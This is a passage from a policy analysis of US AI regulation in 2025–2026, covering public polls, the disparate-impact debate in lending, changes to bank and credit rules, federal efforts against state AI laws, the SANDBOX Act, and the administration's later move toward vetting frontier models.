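Khosla and colleagues quoted a Gallup finding that 80% of US adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer such rules. Gallup ran the survey in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. The result is good evidence against sweeping deregulation, but respondents were choosing between two general priorities, and few were probably thinking of specific rules such as those on brake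 pedals or bank paperwork.

They also cited a Pew Research Center finding that 55% of adults and 57% of AI experts want more control over how AI is used in their lives. Pew did this polling in 2024, so it cannot measure opinion of Trump's AI policy. Wanting more control also doesn't necessarily mean wanting regulation, since an off switch might give a person more control than a federal agency would. Pew's other finding, that both groups worry more about lax regulation than excessive regulation, is more relevant.

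Public Citizen cited a survey in which 62% of adults lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and 59% doubted that industry would act responsibly. It credited the Pew Charitable Trusts, but the figures match a Pew Research Center survey. The first figure is awkward for Public Citizen because people who doubt that the government can regulate AI well may not trust a product more when it is regulated.

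None of these polls measured whether regulation increases the use of AI. Measuring that would require comparing similar products or places with different rules. Richards reported that nearly 60% of small businesses were already using generative AI without the federal framework that Public Citizen considered necessary. Patients and borrowers often have no say in whether a hospital or lender uses AI, so their distrust may not slow adoption much. They could still need protection, and the case for it does not depend on faster adoption.

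### Must a discrimination claim prove intent?

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim. In a disparate-treatment claim, a person argues that someone treated her worse because of her race, sex or another protected characteristic. In a disparate-impact claim, she argues that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. Richards wanted claims about AI to require proof of intent. The NFHA coalition wanted OSTP to affirm that disparate impact applies to AI in housing, lending and employment.

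A model can produce such a disparity without data on anyone's race. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for mortgages, and a model using only their incomes and repayment records would approve 600 from each group. The lender then adds ZIP codes to the model because past borrowers in one area repaid less often. That area is home to 600 of the Black applicants and 100 of the white ones. The model lowers all their scores, which changes the decision from approval to refusal for 30% of them, or 180 Black applicants and 30 white ones. The lender now approves 420 Black applicants and 570 white ones.

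Neighbours with the same finances get the same answer, whatever their race. But the area's poor repayment record may result from past discrimination, for example if lenders used to charge people there higher interest.

Under HUD's 2023 rule on housing discrimination, the refused applicants would first have to show that using ZIP codes causes the gap. The lender could answer that ZIP codes serve a legitimate need, such as predicting who will repay. The applicants could still win by proving that another method, perhaps using each applicant's record of paying rent instead, would meet that need with a smaller gap. The lender loses if rent records predict repayment about as well as ZIP codes, but if they are much worse, it can keep using ZIP codes and the gap remains. The NFHA coalition wrote that the lender must look for an alternative, but under this rule the applicants have to prove that one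 exists.

Richards argued that liability should depend on culpable conduct, because statistical gaps can arise from "benign or system-level noise". He feared that a "disparate-impact-only regime" would produce false accusations and discourage useful models. But under HUD's rule, a gap alone does not make a lender liable, because the lender can justify its method.

Richards also wanted claimants to show that the model "actually incorporated protected-class information". The model in the mortgage example contained no data on race, so the claim would fail. It would apparently fail even if an employee had chosen ZIP codes to keep Black applicants out. Existing law treats the deliberate use of a stand-in for race as intentional discrimination, so this requirement would give claimants less protection than an ordinary intent test does.

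He made the argument while criticising Colorado's AI law, and quoted Governor Jared Polis's statement that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct. But a lot of federal law also covers unintentional discrimination. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971 and in housing in 2015, and Congress wrote the employment doctrine into statute in 1991. The NFHA coalition called the doctrine "the law of the land", which is right for employment and housing. It is less secure for non-housing lending, where it rests mainly on Regulation B and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

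The coalition's main argument for keeping the doctrine is that intent is often hidden or impossible to find in an AI system. The developer may also have had no discriminatory intent at all, in which case even complete records of its meetings would not help the refused applicants. Under an intent test, nobody would have to replace the ZIP codes, even if a fairer method worked just as well and cost nothing.

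The Chamber's side has a better argument than the one Richards made. A developer can often train hundreds of versions of a model that are about equally accurate, and one of them will probably have a smaller racial gap than the version it chose. A claimant can look for that version afterwards, so a lender may never know whether it searched hard enough. President Trump made a related objection in Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. He argued that fear of liability pushes businesses to consider race and balance their results by it. A lender that picks a model for its racial results might then face a claim of intentional discrimination.

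These difficulties are real, but an intent requirement is a drastic answer. Regulators could instead specify how large a gap calls for a search for alternatives, how many alternatives a lender should test and how much accuracy it may refuse to give up. According to the NFHA coalition, responsible lenders want clearer expectations about fairness testing, and the lack of guidance discourages them from doing it. NetChoice, which is on the other side of the debate, also complained that what counts as bias is "impossibly vague".

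Only Congress could impose a general requirement to prove intent in hiring discrimination cases, because disparate impact is written into the statute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could try to remove the doctrine from lending rules by rewriting Regulation B, as it proposed in November 2025.

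## What the government did after comments closed

The Office of Science and Technology Policy had warned respondents that it would not answer them individually. As of December 2026, more than a year after the deadline, it appears to have published no summary of the 793 comments, no list of rules to change and no account of what it passed on to other agencies.

OSTP's director testified to a House science subcommittee about the Action Plan on 14 January 2026. Kratsios (2026), in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, claimed "tremendous progress" on removing barriers to innovation. His only evidence on federal regulation was a sentence saying that the White House had been "working with industry and the American people" since the request's release to relieve innovators of undue burdens. He named no rule and gave no date for any results.

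The fullest outside check is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The institute graded the Plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It rated seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33 from public sources. A recommendation counted as complete if the administration had produced a public document, programme or similar output, even if nothing had changed as a result.

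The Wilson Center credited OSTP with "initiating the promised review" but reported no outcome. Its next two examples were an executive order and a Justice Department task force. Both targeted state laws, although the review was supposed to cover federal ones.

OSTP may have raised comments with agencies privately, so its silence does not prove that nothing happened. A better test is to check when each agency started work on the rules that businesses named and what reasons it gave.

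### Bank models

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced SR 11-7, the model-testing guidance for banks that the Chamber of Commerce had criticised. Few changes since the request match the business letters as closely.

The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Business Roundtable had asked for this exclusion. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

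Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the old and new texts. The regulators dropped the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year and narrowed the definition of a model to exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than list the model and watch for changes. This is close to the exemption for low-risk tools that the Chamber wanted.

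The guidance exempts generative and agentic AI, but banks must still manage the risks of these tools under their general duties, and regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance still covers machine-learning models that score borrowers, if they are neither generative nor agentic.

It is unclear whether OSTP's request led to any of these changes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) credits supervisory experience and "industry feedback" over fifteen years, and neither it nor the OCC's bulletin mentions the request. That feedback could include letters to OSTP, but banks talk to their regulators all the time and could easily have complained to them directly. The OCC had also started making changes while OSTP was still collecting comments. In October 2025, it told community banks that the old guidance did not require them to validate models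 every year.

The head of the American Bankers Association thanked the regulators for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The regulators said they would soon issue a separate request for information on banks' use of AI.

By autumn, banking regulators had changed direction. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. By early November, the OCC had written a framework for examiners on banks' use of "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers agentic systems and credit decisions, and has sections on human oversight, documentation and "Model Risk Management Extensions". The OCC had left agentic AI out of another document within the previous seven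 months.

### Discrimination in lending

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published its final changes to Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and they took effect on 21 July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the bureau removed the "effects test", its term for disparate impact, and changed little else from its proposal of November 2025. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact when it supervised lenders and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

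The Chamber had wanted discrimination claims about AI to require proof of intent, and the CFPB now takes that view for credit. But the change almost certainly did not start with OSTP. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says the rule carries out executive-order directives on fair lending, and Trump signed his order against disparate impact five months before OSTP published its notice. The bureau proposed the rule only weeks after comments closed, which is very little time to draft one from scratch. The rule also isn't specific to AI, since it applies equally to a lender that scores applicants by hand.

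Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) said the rule eliminated a tool for weeding out unintended bias. Borrowers refused a car loan because of their ZIP code can no longer rely on Regulation B's effects test, though mortgage applicants can still rely on the Fair Housing Act. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a court could also decide that the bureau has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

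The CFPB's other two changes concern credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and lenders that discourage people from applying. None of the three changes removes a lender's duty to tell applicants why it refused them, and the Chamber's "explainability safe harbor" was not among them.

### Medical software, vehicles and cloud approvals

In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that advises doctors. Under a 2016 law, such software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can check the basis for its advice. In 2022 the FDA had said that software offering one specific recommendation rather than a list of options was generally a device. In the 2026 revision, the agency said it would not enforce device rules against some of these products when only one recommendation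 makes clinical sense.

OSTP's request may have prompted the revision, given the timing, but software makers had objected to the 2022 guidance from the beginning, and one coalition petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw it. The revision also addresses which products count as devices, whereas the Chamber and TechNet had stressed the problem of updating products that are already regulated devices.

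The government had begun work on vehicle rules before OSTP published its request. In June 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration promised faster decisions on exemptions for cars without manual controls. On 4 September, three weeks before the notice appeared, the Transportation Department announced three rulemakings to adapt safety standards on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights for automated vehicles. The October waiver for driverless trucks was a response to a petition from 2023.

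The changes to FedRAMP's cloud approvals also began before the request. The General Services Administration launched the automated version, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025 and said in August that it would prioritize AI services. OpenAI's letter to OSTP praised the new version, so the letter could hardly have prompted it.

Trump signed an executive order on data centre permits the day the Action Plan came out. The Wilson Center found that an expansion in Richmond was the first data centre project to join FAST-41, a federal programme for coordinating permits, and that a project in Ohio had followed. It found no evidence yet that agencies were issuing permits faster.

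The government apparently did not answer the Johns Hopkins biosecurity researchers' question about which rules on screening synthetic DNA orders applied. As of late August 2026, more than a year after the president's deadline for replacing the 2024 framework, the Wilson Center could find no government-wide replacement.

### The campaign against state laws

The administration was much more visibly active on state AI laws, which OSTP had not asked about. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium on those laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. When Republicans tried again that autumn to pass a moratorium, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to object.

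Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it he set out a series of tasks that might weaken or deter such laws:

- the Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, refer them to the task force and attach conditions to some broadband funding;
- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when consumer protection law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs;
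- the Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard that could preempt conflicting state laws;
- Kratsios and David Sacks would draft legislation for Congress.

The Justice Department created its task force in January. *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026) is a transcript of that month's House hearing, where Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, called the order unconstitutional because it let the administration decide which state laws were too burdensome. Kratsios answered that a patchwork of state laws favours "deep-pocketed" technology companies, which can afford to comply with all of them. His argument is plausible for rules that apply to everyone, but much weaker against California's frontier-safety law, SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

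The FTC's statement, Commerce's list of laws and the broadband conditions were all due on 11 March 2026. None had appeared more than a month later, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The delay also pushed back the Federal Communications Commission's deadline, which was 90 days after Commerce identified the laws. Meanwhile, White House staff were calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed.

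Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that Kratsios avoided giving details of the proposal for Congress at the January hearing. The White House released the proposal in March as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was only four pages long. The White House asked Congress for a national standard that would preempt some state AI laws but leave states their powers over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. It also asked for protection for children, limits on censorship and help for communities near data centres. Its request for more regulatory sandboxes was the closest to the subject of OSTP's notice.

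Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, unveiled the bipartisan, 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the bill would freeze state laws about AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. The freeze resembles the narrower preemption that the International Center for Law & Economics had recommended, but few of the business groups had asked for compulsory audits in return.

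Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so any bill must now pass a different Congress. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members want stricter AI rules but that Trump could veto them. Londono hopes this will produce a light-touch compromise, but it could just as easily produce no law, in which case the states would keep legislating.

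### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would give OSTP a new power to handle companies' requests for relief from federal rules. A company would apply to OSTP, name the rules it wanted an agency to waive or modify for an AI product, and describe the risks to consumers and how it planned to limit them. OSTP would send the application to the agencies that enforce those rules, which would normally have 90 days to decide. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director.

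OSTP would also report to Congress each year on which of the waived rules it should amend or repeal. This resembles the September request, but the government would learn from trials as well as letters. A company's claim that a rule is unnecessary is more credible after the company has operated without the rule for two years, provided someone independent has counted the injuries and complaints.

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argued in September 2026 that the bill would create "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". "Unprecedented" is fair, because although Utah has had an AI sandbox since 2024, no existing federal programme lets companies seek waivers across every agency. The bill's breadth is also a reasonable worry, since almost any product can now include some AI. The Chamber used OSTP's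 request to complain about paper medication guides, and a company could presumably try something similar with a waiver. Any damage would depend on whether agencies were willing to refuse and how often OSTP sided with the company on appeal.

Cruz introduced the bill in September 2025. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it in a Senate that his party no longer controls.

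A narrower version appeared in the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency markets. In a joint letter, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the American Civil Liberties Union, the AI Now Institute and others opposed section 10509, on "AI Innovation Labs", objecting that it would let companies waive financial regulations to use AI (Center for Democracy and Technology, *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI*, 2026).

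### From removing rules to vetting models

During 2026 the administration became much more worried about the most capable models. In March, according to people cited by the Wilson Center, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that their new system was an "unstoppable weapon". In June, after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the model's safeguards, the government temporarily restricted access for non-US persons. By contrast, OpenAI had asked OSTP to loosen export controls on safety testing by foreign employees.

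Trump had signed another executive order on AI by 3 June, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) noted. By the end of the month, his administration was proposing a system for vetting AI models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing Politico, reported that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden proposed. Their complaint is understandable, because companies can't plan for restrictions that arrive without warning the way they can for published rules, even burdensome ones.

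Officials also drafted an order to create a self-regulatory body for companies that make the most advanced models. The order stalled inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

This shift did not undo the changes the regulators had made for banks and lenders in April. It mostly affected developers, who had previously faced few federal rules. CCIA had told OSTP that it could not identify any federal rules that held back AI development, which would have been harder to say a year later.

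On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton still used some of the earlier language, promising to assess AI's risks while preventing regulation that stifles innovation (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). He also has to deal with what Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, called "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

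The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models. Its first requests did not include a list of federal rules to repeal.

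The government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said this had raised concerns about the centre's independence. If political staff can influence the centre's results, two proposals in OSTP's docket are harder to defend. OpenAI wanted companies that work with the centre to be exempt from state frontier-safety laws, and the Johns Hopkins researchers wanted the centre to set standards for biological testing.

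On 3 December 2026 the task force's chairs and the heads of AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reported that one goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Public Citizen had asked OSTP to make independent audits compulsory, but the accord is nonbinding, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.
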